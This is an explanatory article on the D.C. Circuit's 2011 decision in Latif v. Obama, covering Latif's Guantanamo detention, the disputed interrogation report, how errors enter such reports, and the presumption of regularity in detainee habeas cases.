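# The Presumption of Regularity for Intelligence Reports in Latif v. Obama

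## Latif's detention and the single report against him

*Latif v. Obama* (2011) is a decision of the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) about how far judges must trust the government's intelligence reports. Adnan Farhan Abd Al Latif, a Yemeni prisoner at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, had asked a federal court to order his release. The government's case against him depended on one document, a heavily redacted summary of an interview with him in late December 2001, which the judges called the Report. The D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that a trial judge must presume that such a summary correctly records what the prisoner said unless the prisoner rebuts the presumption with sufficient evidence. Lawyers call this a presumption of regularity, meaning an assumption that officials did their duty properly.

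Latif grew up in 'Udayn, a village in the Ibb region of Yemen. The trial judge gave his year of birth as 1976, though the Report lists it as "circa 1981". In 1994 he injured his head in a car accident, and the Yemeni government paid for his treatment at the Islamic Hospital in Amman, Jordan. In August 2001 he left Yemen for Pakistan and soon went on to the area around Kabul, Afghanistan. Pakistani forces, described as police by the trial judge and as the military by the appeals court, seized him near the Afghan border in late 2001. In late December they handed him over to the United States, which sent him to Guantanamo in mid-January 2002. He was still a prisoner there when he died in September 2012.

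During those years parts of the US government were willing to release or transfer him. In June 2004 the Defense Department's Criminal Investigation Task Force recommended his release. A second memorandum, from the task force that runs the prison, recommended sending him to another country for continued detention and described him as "not known to have participated in combatant/terrorist training". In 2007 the government decided to transfer him once it had made diplomatic arrangements, but it never completed them. Latif's lawyers later cited this history as a sign that officials had put little weight on the Report. The history is suggestive evidence at most, because a government may transfer a man it still believes it could lawfully hold, and the second memorandum assumed that another country would keep detaining him.

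### Two accounts of one journey

Both sides agreed that a man named Ibrahim, whom Latif met in 2000, prompted the journey. They disagreed about why Latif went and what he did near Kabul. *Abdah v. Obama* (2010), the trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, contains the fullest public text of the Report's key paragraph, headed "History", in a version the government released in 2012. It also sets out Latif's account, drawn from his later interrogations, his statements to military review boards and a written declaration of May 2009.

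| | According to the Report | According to Latif |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim | Ibrahim al-Alawi, from Ibb, talked about jihad and persuaded him to go to Afghanistan | Ibrahim Alawi, a charity worker from Ibb, promised him free medical care in Pakistan |
| The way there | By car to Sana'a, by air to Karachi, by taxi to Quetta, then to Kandahar, where he spent three days at Ibrahim's house | By air to Pakistan, then on in search of Ibrahim, to Kandahar in some tellings and straight to Kabul in others |
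| Near Kabul | The Taliban trained him with weapons and put him on the front line under a commander called Abu Fazl; he "never fired a shot" | He stayed at an Islamic studies center, where an imam called Abdul Fadel was in charge of the mosque, and waited for Ibrahim to arrange treatment |
| Companions | Men from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and either the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain, whom he met while with the Taliban | Teachers at the center, some of them with similar names and the same home countries |
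| The way out | After Kabul fell he went to Jalalabad and crossed into Pakistan with fleeing Arabs and an Afghan guide | He fled the bombing in November 2001, spent about a month in a village, and followed an Afghan guide to the border |

The front line in the Report was north of Kabul, where the Taliban faced the Northern Alliance, the Afghan forces that the United States supported. Ordinary details surround the incriminating paragraph: Latif's mother's name, his village, his height and weight, a lost passport, and 4,000 Pakistani rupees in his pocket. These details were useful to the government because they tied the document to Latif and no one else.

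Latif denied making the incriminating statements, though he did not deny that an interview took place or claim that anyone had forced him to speak. He argued that either the interviewers had misunderstood him or someone had attributed another man's words to him. Anything he said had to be translated from Arabic into English before it was written down.

He also had papers to support the medical story. In a letter of August 1994, a doctor at the hospital in Amman confirmed that Latif had come in with a head injury and described a broken skull and a hole in the left eardrum. In August 1999, Yemen's Ministry of Public Health recommended that he go abroad again for tests and surgery, at his own expense. The American official who filled out an intake form when Latif entered US custody noted that he had been carrying "medical papers" when the Pakistanis seized him. The form is dated 31 December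 2001, within days of the Report. According to his lawyers, he gave the same basic story from then until 2009, in more than a dozen statements and interrogation summaries.

The government answered that Latif's story had changed too often to be true. He had gone to Kabul "just to look around", according to his intake form, but another early record said he went to help Ibrahim improve the Islamic center. He claimed to have spent three months in the Jordanian hospital, but the hospital's letter showed five days. Military doctors who examined him on his way to Guantanamo had found no significant illness. The government also found the timing of his departure from Kabul suspicious, because civilians had begun to flee in mid-September 2001 but Latif left in November, at about the time the Taliban abandoned the city.

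The parties also disputed who Ibrahim was. The government contended that he was Abu Khalud, an al Qaeda facilitator also known as Ibrahim Ba'alawi, who had sent other Yemenis to Afghanistan by much the same route. If so, Latif had probably gone to fight. Latif replied that Alawi and Ba'alawi are different names, both common in Yemen. He also argued that the descriptions did not match, because his Ibrahim was thin and between thirty and forty, while most of the prisoners who described Abu Khalud remembered a heavy man in his twenties or about thirty. Neither side's evidence about Ibrahim directly showed what Latif did once he reached Kabul, so the government needed the Report to establish that.

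### The law that governed the case

Latif challenged his detention by petitioning for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge decides whether a prisoner's detention is lawful and orders his release if it is not. Congress had tried to close the courts to Guantanamo prisoners in 2006, but the U.S. Supreme Court recognized their constitutional right to habeas corpus in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). According to the American Society of International Law's *Supreme Court Holds that Noncitizens Detained at Guantanamo Have a Constitutional Right*, five justices ruled that the government could not replace habeas review with military fact-finding followed by a limited appeal.

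*Boumediene* entitles a detainee to a "meaningful opportunity" to show that the government is holding him unlawfully. At a minimum, the detainee must be able to add to the record, and the judge must have the power to assess whether the government's evidence is sufficient, to admit and consider evidence in the detainee's favor, to decide the case on the law and the facts, and to order release. The Supreme Court left most other questions to the lower courts, including how much the government has to prove. Much of the dispute in *Latif* is about whether the opportunity remains meaningful when courts apply a presumption in the government's favor.

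The government had to prove that Latif was a member of al Qaeda or the Taliban. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had authorized the President to use force against those responsible, and the D.C. Circuit read that statute as permitting the detention of anyone who was "part of" either group. Under that reading, the government could detain a man who trained with the Taliban and served on its front line even if he never fired his weapon.

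Under the order that governed the Guantanamo cases in the trial court, the government had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that a claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence was evenly balanced, Latif was to go free. The D.C. Circuit has never held that the Constitution requires this standard. In *Latif*, as in earlier cases, it assumed the standard without deciding the question. Days before the trial ruling, another D.C. Circuit panel had said it doubted the standard was necessary.

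Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that it is true. Federal courts normally exclude it unless it fits a recognized exception. In Guantanamo cases, the D.C. Circuit had ruled in *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010) that judges must always admit hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it based on signs of its reliability. The Report was therefore admissible, but the trial judge could still give it little weight. The judge had to decide this from written evidence alone, because neither side called a live witness and Latif chose not to testify.

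An appeals court reviews a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error. It overturns a finding only if the whole of the evidence gives it a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. If the evidence permits two views, the judge's choice between them cannot be clear error. The reliability of evidence is a question of fact, so an appeals court would defer to a trial judge's finding that the Report was unreliable. But whether he should have begun by presuming the Report accurate is a question of law, which an appeals court decides without deferring to the trial judge.

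### Judge Kennedy's ruling

Judge Henry Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case on 7 and 8 June 2010 and granted Latif's petition on 21 July. According to JURIST's *Federal judge grants Yemeni Guantanamo detainee's habeas petition* (2010), he ordered Latif's immediate release. In an earlier order, Kennedy had agreed to presume that government records like the Report were authentic, meaning they were what they purported to be, but refused to presume them accurate. He therefore weighed the Report as he would any other evidence.

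Kennedy accepted that the statements the Report attributed to Latif would justify detaining him if he had made them, and wrote that he did not take them lightly. He gave three reasons for not relying on them.

He first raised a serious question about whether the Report reflected Latif's words. The government had supplied nothing to confirm that the people who produced the document had taken enough care to make it accurate. The small portion he could see contained factual errors, including a garbled account of the trip to the Jordanian hospital. He inferred that poor translation, sloppy notetaking or some other fault had produced an incorrect summary.

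Kennedy also found no independent evidence to corroborate the incriminating statements as they applied to Latif. No other detainee had seen him at a training camp or in battle, and none had described fleeing Afghanistan with him. The government had shown that the Report was consistent with what other men did in 2001, when there was fighting north of Kabul and many Taliban fighters retreated through Jalalabad and followed guides into Pakistan. Kennedy did not think this showed that Latif was one of them.

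The third reason was that Latif had offered a plausible alternative explanation for his travels. Kennedy acknowledged "inconsistencies and unanswered questions" in it, but he thought its fundamentals had stayed the same and that the medical letters supported it. The two early records that the government treated as rival cover stories did not persuade him. Going to Kabul to look around was compatible with waiting there for treatment. As for helping Ibrahim at the center, Latif had told a military review board that it was "him to help me, not me helping him". Kennedy did not think it mattered whether the injury would have prevented Latif from fighting, because a lasting injury for which he might have sought treatment was enough.

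Kennedy ruled only that the government had not met its burden of proof under the preponderance standard, and he did not think he had to go further. He did not find that the Report was false, and he said that he was not disregarding it. He called Latif's story plausible and "not incredible" but did not expressly find that it was true. This guarded wording gave the government one of its arguments on appeal.

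### The appeal and the blacked-out pages

Judges Janice Rogers Brown, Karen LeCraft Henderson and David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit heard argument in the government's appeal on 15 March 2011 and decided the case on 14 October 2011. Brown, writing for herself and Henderson, vacated Kennedy's order granting Latif's petition and sent the case back for the trial court to weigh all the evidence again, this time applying the presumption. Henderson wrote separately because she would have reversed and ended the case in the government's favor. Tatel dissented and would have upheld the order.

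Despite their disagreements, all three judges accepted that Latif's detention was lawful if the Report accurately summarized what he told his interrogators. "On this we all agree," Brown wrote in *Latif v. Obama* (2012), the fuller text of the D.C. Circuit's decision. Tatel wrote that everyone also conceded that the detention was unlawful if Kennedy's findings of fact stood. In most disputes over an informant's report, a judge would still have to ask whether the informant told the truth. Here the supposed informant was Latif himself, talking about his own conduct. He never argued that he had made the statements but had been lying or under pressure, so he had no defense left once a court accepted that the Report recorded him correctly.

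At first the public could read none of this, because the opinions were classified. On the day of the decision, the judges directed the government to explain why they should not publish the opinions with only the classified material removed, and on 9 November 2011 the D.C. Circuit ordered the release of a redacted version. About a quarter of Brown's 53 pages was missing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Major win for U.S. on detainees*. In her discussion of the evidence, ten pages in a row were black except for one footnote. Kennedy's ruling was also heavily redacted when it came out in August 2010. In that first public version, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Abdah v. Obama* (2010), the pages that describe the Report are blank. The ruling was so heavily redacted that it was "hard to assess", according to a Georgetown Law note on the case, *Abdah v. Obama*.

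The D.C. Circuit released a fuller text of the appeal opinions on 27 April 2012. The government had reviewed the classified passages again, and the court granted its motion to publish the opinions with the redactions it proposed. The government reissued Kennedy's ruling at about the same time. One blogger who followed the case closely complained, in emptywheel's *The Government Continues to Play Redaction Games with Latif*, that the government had mainly uncovered material that made Brown's opinion look better. The complaint has some force, since the government was a party to the case and was choosing what outsiders could read. But the new version of Kennedy's ruling also revealed pages that helped Latif, including Kennedy's list of the Report's mistakes.

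Redactions still hide the name of the agency or unit that produced the Report, where and in what circumstances its staff interviewed Latif, and most of what government witnesses wrote in declarations about how such reports are made. They also hide an error on the Report's first page that, according to Tatel, even the majority called an "obvious mistake". One whole subsection of Brown's opinion is redacted. Tatel's reply to it shows that it dealt with evidence that Latif had stayed at al Qaeda guesthouses, and that Kennedy had found this evidence did not implicate him, but the evidence itself is redacted in the dissent too.

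Kennedy and Latif's lawyers received a heavily redacted copy of the Report. Tatel noted that only portions of a few of its pages were legible (the numbers are themselves blacked out). Kennedy also did not have the interviewers' original notes. During the appeal, the government said that it had found the notes and that they confirmed the Report. It showed them to Latif's lawyers in some form, but neither court considered them.

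An outside reader can therefore closely follow one part of the argument, the comparison between the "History" paragraph and what Latif told later interrogators. Outsiders cannot judge the guesthouse evidence. For the most part, they also cannot judge whether the people and methods behind this particular report could be trusted, the question that most sharply divided the majority and the dissent. How American interrogators generally turned a prisoner's words into a written report is better documented, in other Guantanamo rulings and in the military's own descriptions of its paperwork.

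## How interrogation reports are made and where errors enter

Most of the evidence in the Guantanamo cases consisted of documents that government agencies had written for their own use. In Latif's case, Kennedy noted that they were not direct statements by the people whose knowledge they reflected. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FBI agents summarized interviews on FD-302 forms, while the Criminal Investigation Task Force used Form 40s. The Defense Department also wrote Intelligence Information Reports, which record what it has learned from human sources. One such report in the record was based on an FBI summary of another prisoner's interrogation, so its readers were one document further from what he had said.

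Interrogation reports are raw intelligence, not finished accounts written for a judge. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Al Odah v. United States* (2009), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly described intelligence work as a cycle of five steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. Material that has not been through all five is "unfinished", and according to the government, analysts may not have fully assessed its reliability, validity and relevance alongside other intelligence. A later government declaration added that the cycle is not mechanical and varies between specialties, but Kollar-Kotelly did not think this changed the point. An analyst who receives a doubtful report can wait for others before relying on it, but a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner may have only the raw report.

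### From the question to the written summary

On 6 May 2010, eleven weeks before he ruled for Latif, Kennedy listed six points at which an error can enter an interrogation report. He did so in *Odah v. Obama*, a separate case from Kollar-Kotelly's *Al Odah*. Tatel later quoted the list in his dissent from the D.C. Circuit's *Latif* decision.

Errors can enter before the prisoner speaks, because the interpreter has to understand the interrogator's question and translate it correctly. If the interpreter translates "training" with a broader word for instruction, a man who studied the Koran might truthfully answer yes. The prisoner must then understand the interpreter. Spoken Arabic varies a good deal from country to country, and a prisoner who misunderstands a question may still give an answer that makes sense to everyone in the room.

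The interpreter must next understand the reply and translate it into English. Names are particularly difficult because Arabic names have no single English spelling. In summaries of Latif's interrogations, the surname of the man who helped him appears as Aliwee, A'lim and Alawi, and the man's charity as Hikmat, Al Hijma and Gameiat Al Hekma. A reader can usually guess that such variants refer to the same person or group, but the extra syllable mattered in the dispute over Alawi and Ba'alawi.

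The interrogator then has to understand the interpreter's English and take accurate notes. Those notes can be hard for even a careful outsider to read. In an FBI interrogator's handwritten notes from May 2002, Ibrahim's surname looks something like "Allum", and Kennedy could not be sure of more than the first three letters.

Last, the interrogator turns the notes into a summary, which Kennedy observed may happen "at a later time". By then memory has faded, and the writer may have to guess at an abbreviation or a half-finished sentence. A summary also leaves things out, and if it omits the questions, a prisoner's "yes" to a leading question can read like a statement he volunteered. Tatel later compared the whole process to the children's game of telephone.

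Kennedy wrote that he had learned from the Guantanamo cases that the summaries were not necessarily accurate and that any inaccuracies were "usually impossible to detect". A mistranslated answer normally produces a clear English sentence with nothing to mark it as wrong. To catch the mistake, a judge needs another version of the conversation, such as a recording, the original notes or testimony from someone who was in the room. In Latif's case, the record held only brief summaries of his interrogations, not verbatim transcripts.

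Interrogators' notes may not always have survived. In an affidavit, Kuebler (2008), a lawyer for the Guantanamo prisoner Omar Khadr, quoted a written procedure that permitted interrogation units called Tiger Teams to destroy handwritten notes once they had prepared their formal reports. The stated reason was that interrogators might have to testify, and that keeping few documents "can minimize certain legal issues". Kuebler was arguing for his client, but the quoted words come from the procedure. They don't show how often interrogators destroyed their notes.

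A full transcript protects against error better than a summary, but people dispute transcripts too. In April 2026 a defense lawyer told a military commission that the Defense Department's transcript of a Guantanamo tribunal hearing, made shortly after the hearing, differed from what people had said there. This is one side's claim, recorded in a transcript from the Office of Military Commissions, not a finding.

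### How small errors add up

Even a small chance of error at each of the six steps adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step preserves a statement's meaning 98% of the time, independently of the others. The statement then comes through all six intact about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). If each step is 95% faithful, the figure falls to about 74%. Copying the statement into another report adds a seventh step and lowers the two figures to about 87% and 70%.

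These percentages are assumed rather than measured from real reports, but they help separate the reliability of a single statement from that of a whole report. If each step is 98% accurate, any single statement is very probably right, and the accuracy of each step would have to fall to about 89% before the statement was as likely to be wrong as right. Yet a report containing ten such statements has only about a 30% chance of getting them all right, if errors in the statements are independent. A judge could therefore reasonably expect mistakes in most reports and still think that a particular sentence was more likely than not correct.

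Real errors are probably not independent, because the same two people handle nearly every step. The interpreter translates both the question and the answer, so a poor grasp of the prisoner's dialect will damage both. An interrogator who misunderstands the English will carry the mistake into his notes and summary, however careful he is. If he already believes that the prisoner is a fighter, he may interpret every unclear passage to fit that belief. But a follow-up question may expose a misunderstanding, and a second session may clear up an odd detail from the first, so a real interview can be more accurate than the multiplication suggests.

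When errors cluster in bad interviews, finding one mistake in a report is evidence that the rest of it is less reliable. In another invented example, nine interviews out of ten go well and preserve 95% of statements accurately, while the tenth goes badly and preserves only 35%. The average is still 89%. But if a judge finds that one statement in a report is wrong, the chance that the report came from a bad interview rises from 10% to about 59%, and the chance that any other statement in it is right falls from 89% to about 60%. If errors were independent, finding one would not change the odds for the others.

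The calculation treats all errors alike, which is a serious limitation. It counts writing "hand" for "head" as a failure, just as it would count turning a stay at a school into service on a front line. Much more has to go wrong to produce the second kind of mistake, so no single percentage can describe both.

### The mistakes that came to light

Trial judges did find errors in the government's reports. In *Al Mutairi v. United States* (2009), another of Kollar-Kotelly's cases, the government had maintained for more than three years that the prisoner manned an anti-aircraft weapon in Afghanistan, a claim that rested on a typographical error in an interrogation report. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0*, a study of the Guantanamo rulings by Benjamin Wittes, Robert Chesney and Larkin Reynolds, describes the result as a misidentification. Such an error would be just as damaging if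 the interpreter and interrogator had understood the prisoner perfectly.

In *Al Odah*, three reports gave wrong dates because interrogators or interpreters had confused the Gregorian calendar with the Hijri calendar, the Islamic lunar calendar. A man who says that he traveled in "the eighth month" of 2001 could mean August or the eighth Hijri month, which fell in October and November that year, after the attacks of 11 September. The government itself argued that the dates were wrong, in the same case in which it asked Kollar-Kotelly to presume its evidence accurate. She noted that it never tried to show at the hearing that anyone had corrected the reports.

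In *Al Rabiah v. United States* (2009), two reports summarized the same interrogation but disagreed, and the government did not try to reconcile them. Such a disagreement is unusually useful to a judge because the prisoner cannot have caused it by changing his story between sessions. At least one summary must have been wrong or incomplete.

Latif's file contained contradictions beyond those in the Report. Guantanamo documents described him as both Bangladeshi and Yemeni, and as both having and not having graduated from a religious school, according to emptywheel's *Exhibits in Latif SCOTUS Petition Prove Intelligence Summaries Not Entitled to Presumption* (2012). The post argues that reporting at Guantanamo was fairly orderly by May 2002, and that if errors occurred there, courts had less reason to trust a report from the less organized period before it. The comparison is sensible, but the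 contradiction about nationality is the stronger example, because Latif may have given different answers about his schooling but is much less likely to have told an interrogator that he came from Bangladesh.

All of these errors surfaced because someone could compare the report with another document or fact. This fits Kennedy's view that most errors stay hidden. The examples show how reports can go wrong, but the handful of errors judges found in a very large body of documents is a poor guide to how many existed.

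A mismatch between an interrogation report and other records does not always reveal who made the mistake. According to Al Odah's interrogation reports, he stayed in Dubai for as much as a week on his way to Afghanistan, but his travel records showed that he left the day after he arrived. Kollar-Kotelly concluded that he had said something false and thought it unlikely that he had simply forgotten, which was reasonable given the other weaknesses in his account. But an error by an interpreter or note-taker could have produced the same mismatch, and a reader could not tell the difference from the summary alone.

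Judges rarely had the information they needed to assess the people who produced the reports. In *Sulayman v. Obama* (2010), the court found nothing in the record about the qualifications of the interpreters behind many of the intelligence reports. In Latif's case, Tatel described the translators and writers as unidentified and of unknown quality. The legible parts of the Report did not show whether one person had done several of the jobs or a different person had done each, so the number of separate chances for error is unknown. Brown wrote that the problems Latif cited, which included chaotic conditions, the use of interpreters, transcription errors and heavy redaction, were typical of Guantanamo interrogation reports.

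### Presumptions in the trial court, 2008 to 2011

After *Boumediene*, the trial court in Washington faced more than 200 habeas cases from Guantanamo, according to the *Government's Brief Regarding Procedural Framework Issues* (2008). Most of the judges agreed to let Judge Thomas Hogan write a common set of procedures. Hogan issued his case management order on 6 November 2008 and amended it that December. Individual judges then adopted it or wrote their own versions.

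The order expressly allowed a judge to presume the government's evidence authentic and accurate, subject to rebuttal, if the government showed that this was "necessary to alleviate an undue burden presented by the particular habeas corpus proceeding". Hogan thus left the choice to the judge in each case, and did not say that intelligence reports as a class deserved a presumption. Judge Richard Leon's version, in the case that became *Al-Bihani*, similarly left him to decide for any piece of government evidence whether to presume it accurate, authentic or both.

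The government repeatedly asked courts to presume that its reports were both authentic and accurate. It relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which four Supreme Court justices had said that a rebuttable presumption in favor of the government's evidence could be constitutional in the case of an American citizen held by the military. Many trial judges presumed that the reports were authentic, often by analogy with ordinary business records, which courts trust because an organization makes and keeps them routinely. But they would not presume that the reports were accurate, and Brookings found no public ruling before the *Latif* appeal that granted the government that presumption.

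| Judge | Cases | Presumed the government's documents authentic? |
|---|---|---|
| Gladys Kessler | *Ahmed*, *Mohammed* and the *Al Adahi* cases | Yes |
| Ricardo Urbina | *Hatim*, *Alsabri* | Yes |
| Paul Friedman | *Almerfedi* | Yes |
| Henry Kennedy | *Latif* | Yes |
| James Robertson | *Awad*, *Salahi*, *Khalifh* | In effect, by admitting everything and then weighing it |
| Colleen Kollar-Kotelly | *Al Mutairi*, *Al Odah*, *Al Rabiah*, *Al Kandari* | No |
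| Rosemary Collyer | *Barhoumi* | No |

The concession on authenticity helped the government little. Most of the cases depended on what prisoners had told interrogators, not on physical objects or seized papers of doubtful origin, and an authentic summary of an interrogation may still be a bad one. Prisoners continued to object that documents might not be authentic, but the Brookings study found no case in which a judge disbelieved the government about what a document was.

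Kessler gave the most useful account of how to judge one without a presumption. In *Ahmed v. Obama* (May 2009) she saw "absolutely no reason" to presume the facts in the government's exhibits accurate, because the parties hotly disputed many of them. She listed factors that a judge should consider instead:

- whether the statement is consistent with other evidence
- the conditions in which officials obtained the exhibit and the statements in it
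- the accuracy of the translation and transcription
- whether the speaker had personal knowledge of what he described
- how many levels of hearsay separate the document from the speaker
- whether the speaker later took the statement back

Kessler did not present the list as complete. Some factors concern whether the report records the speaker correctly, and others whether the speaker was right or honest. She also tried to keep the government's burden manageable, explaining in a later case that refusing the presumption did not require the government to call every source as a witness or lay a separate foundation for each document.

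Robertson wrote in *Awad v. Obama* (2009) that a presumption that the government's evidence was reliable and credible "goes too far", because it would seem to require the prisoner to rebut it when the government bore the burden of proof. Kollar-Kotelly went further than either of them and refused to presume even authenticity. The government had argued that wartime conditions made its evidence hard to authenticate in the normal way. She thought the same conditions were a reason for caution, since in many instances the government could not trace who had handled a document or explain where it came from. She again refused both presumptions in *Al Kandari v. United States* (2010), because "[s]imply assuming" that the evidence was accurate and authentic would not help her assess it.

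Judges who did not apply a presumption usually still admitted the government's evidence and decided later how much weight to give it. There were exceptions, especially before the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2010 that hearsay was always admissible. In *Bihani v. Obama*, a separate case from the *Al-Bihani* appeal, Judge Reggie Walton deferred ruling on objections to some interrogation reports but excluded a translation of a letter that the prisoner had written at Guantanamo.

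The government could win under the more common approach. In *Barhoumi*, Collyer relied on an English translation of a diary even though she had refused to presume the documents accurate or authentic. Barhoumi objected on appeal that the government had not supplied the Arabic original or any information about the translator. The D.C. Circuit found that objection "troubling" and accepted that the translation made the diary somewhat less reliable, but it upheld Collyer's decision after examining the other signs of reliability. The government also won *Al Odah* and *Al Kandari*, where Kollar-Kotelly had denied it both presumptions. Al Odah had admitted to a day's rifle training at a Taliban-run camp and to carrying a rifle into the Tora Bora mountains, so the case against him did not depend on a single disputed summary.

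According to Brookings, no ruling before the *Latif* appeal depended on either presumption. This makes it harder to argue that the government needed a presumption of accuracy to defend its detentions in general. It might still need one in the rarer case where it has little evidence besides one report and the prisoner denies having said what is in it.

On 26 August 2009, two days after *Al Odah*, Judge Kennedy refused to presume accuracy in Latif's case. He adopted the reasons Judge Kessler had given in *Ahmed* and Judge Kollar-Kotelly in *Al Mutairi*. The government asked again for the presumption on appeal. Judge Brown said the trial judges had been reluctant to grant it partly because they confused accuracy with truth. Judge Tatel denied that they had been confused.

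## What the presumption assumes and what it leaves open

American courts presumed that officials did their duty long before they were asked to apply that presumption to interrogation reports. The standard wording comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926), a dispute about German patents that the US government had seized under a First World War statute. In 1919 the government began selling the patents, for $271,850 in all, to a new company that would license them to American manufacturers. The statute required a public sale to the highest bidder unless the President gave public-interest reasons for selling another way. The President had delegated that decision to Frank Polk, a State Department official, who approved private sales. The government later sued to undo the sales, arguing among other things that Polk had not known the material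 facts.

The Supreme Court replied that courts presume public officers "have properly discharged their official duties" unless there is "clear evidence to the contrary". It therefore assumed that Polk knew the facts, and it refused to review the reasons he had given. The presumption worked against the government here, because the government was trying to show that its own officials had been at fault. The dispute was also only about Polk's own conduct, not about whether he had correctly written down what another person told him.

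Courts have since used the formula to fill gaps in the evidence. In *United States v. Barry*, a court assumed that a soldier who left the service in September 1919 had received a required written notice about his insurance premiums, although the agreed facts did not mention one.

The D.C. Circuit's *Riggs National Corporation and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002) is closer to *Latif* because it concerned the accuracy of a document. Riggs Bank had lent money to the Central Bank of Brazil, which agreed to pay the Brazilian tax on Riggs's interest. Riggs claimed a credit for that tax against its US taxes and offered official Brazilian receipts as proof of payment. The US Tax Court did not trust the receipts because spreadsheets sent with them reported a subsidy after June 1985, although Brazil had stopped paying it by then. The Tax Court reasoned that a bank that had paid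 the tax would not have made that mistake.

The D.C. Circuit reversed. It said the receipts were not conclusive, but it presumed them correct and held that only "clear and specific evidence" could rebut them. Mistakes in the accompanying papers might be clerical errors and did not show that the tax had gone unpaid. The receipts recorded the Brazilian government's own business and did not rely on a separate informant who might have lied, so if they were accurate, the tax had been paid.

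Judge Brown repeated the formula in the D.C. Circuit's *Sussman v. United States Marshals Service* (2007), in which a man sought government records about himself. In some disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, a requester who alleges official misconduct faces a lower standard and needs only evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the misconduct "might have occurred". Sussman's "bare and undeveloped" allegations failed even that test. Judge Tatel sat on the panels in both *Riggs* and *Sussman* and dissented in neither, so his later disagreement with Brown was only about how far the doctrine extends.

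### The rule in *Latif*

The D.C. Circuit held that in Guantanamo habeas cases a rebuttable presumption of regularity applies to official government records, including intelligence reports like the one about Latif. It is unclear how far that category extends, because Judge Brown's opinion also refers more narrowly to "intelligence documents of the sort at issue here", and redactions hide much of what it says about that sort. In a footnote, Judge Henderson wrote that the facts surrounding hearsay may not always justify the presumption. She thought it suited this case because of the type of report involved, but the description of that type is redacted.

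A record must also contain enough for a judge to assess it. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the decision of a military tribunal whose rules already presumed the government's evidence accurate. The court rejected intelligence documents containing bare assertions from anonymous sources. It explained that a prisoner has no practical way to rebut evidence if the tribunal cannot assess whether it is reliable. Brown thought the Report passed this test because it was presented as a summary of an interview with Latif himself and contained an account that a judge could compare with other evidence.

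When a record qualifies, the judge presumes that the official identified the source and summarized the source's statements correctly. Latif disputed both points, and the presumption of authenticity that Kennedy had granted did not settle either one.

Brown described two people, the source and the official who records him, but the presumption also covers the interpreter's work. In *Thoughts on Latif #1* (2011), Benjamin Wittes, a co-author of the Brookings study, wrote that the government previously had to persuade the judge that an interview was accurately translated, recorded and summarized, and that the relevant statements were probably true. After *Latif*, judges were to presume that the translation, recording and summary were accurate unless there was some reason for doubt, and the government had to prove only the truth of the statements.

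This addresses most of the six places where Kennedy had said errors could enter a report, but it applies poorly to one. If a prisoner misunderstands a correctly translated question, the interpreter and the interrogator may both do their jobs well and still produce a misleading summary.

The traditional formula presumes that an official did his duty, whereas the *Latif* rule presumes that the result was correct. For some tasks the two are nearly the same, since a clerk who follows the procedure for stamping incoming mail will normally stamp the right date. But an interrogator may follow every instruction and still write down something the prisoner did not mean. Yin (2011), writing for JURIST, objected that even a witness testifying in good faith may be mistaken, and that the presumption takes away the detainee's equivalent of cross-examining that witness. This objection applies even if the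 officials were honest.

According to the D.C. Circuit, if the detainee does not rebut the presumption once it applies, the judge must treat the record as accurate, even without further corroboration. The government still has the ultimate burden of proving that the detention is lawful.

Brown was not entirely consistent about what happens when nobody rebuts the presumption. In one passage she wrote that it "requires" a court to treat the record as accurate, but in another that it "only permits" a court to conclude that someone made the statements. The D.C. Circuit had drawn this kind of distinction in *Legille v. Dann* (1976), a patent case, between a presumption, which compels a conclusion when there is no contrary evidence, and an inference, which a judge may draw or not. The mandatory version fits the outcome in *Latif* better. The majority vacated Kennedy's order partly because he had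 refused to apply the presumption, and he would have been free to refuse if it were only a permission.

Brown pointed out that a detainee who introduces a government record can benefit from the presumption too. But it will usually help him less than it helps the government. Suppose Latif relied on a later interrogation summary in which he said that he went to Kabul for medical treatment. The presumption would establish that he said so, but the government could accept that and still argue that he was lying. Showing that a prisoner made a statement is much more useful when the government is relying on it as a confession.

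### Accuracy and truth

Brown insisted that the presumption "implies nothing about the truth" of what a source said. An official may correctly record a lie or a statement coerced from the prisoner. She thought the trial judges had overlooked this when they refused to presume the government's evidence accurate. In *Ahmed*, Judge Kessler had declined to presume the accuracy of "the facts contained in the Government's exhibits", and the prisoner alleged that interrogators had obtained the relevant statements by torture. Brown read this as a refusal to presume the statements true. She agreed with that refusal, but said that a presumption of regularity would not have required Kessler to presume they were true.

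Tatel answered that the majority had cited no case in which a trial judge referred to a presumption of truth or the government asked for one. Kessler had listed the accuracy of translation and transcription among the things she needed to assess, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly had worried in *Al Mutairi* about mistakes in translating and transcribing interrogations. Tatel accepted that doubts about a report's accuracy also raise doubts about its truth, but he saw no reason to think the judges had confused the two.

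Brown had some support for her claim, because lawyers did use "accuracy" in both senses. The original Brookings study, which Wittes quoted after the ruling, said that to presume evidence accurate was to presume that it "establishes that which it is offered to prove". That goes well beyond correct recording. A later edition separated this meaning from the narrower one, that someone recorded a statement without error, and said that the D.C. Circuit appeared to mean the latter.

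Tatel nevertheless had the better argument about why the judges refused. A judge worried about both false confessions and bad translations has reason to reject either presumption. The typographical error in *Al Mutairi*, which misidentified the prisoner as an anti-aircraft gunner, was exactly the kind of recording error that a court applying Brown's presumption would assume had not occurred. Even if Kessler misunderstood what the government wanted, correcting the misunderstanding would not show that interrogators recorded their prisoners' statements correctly.

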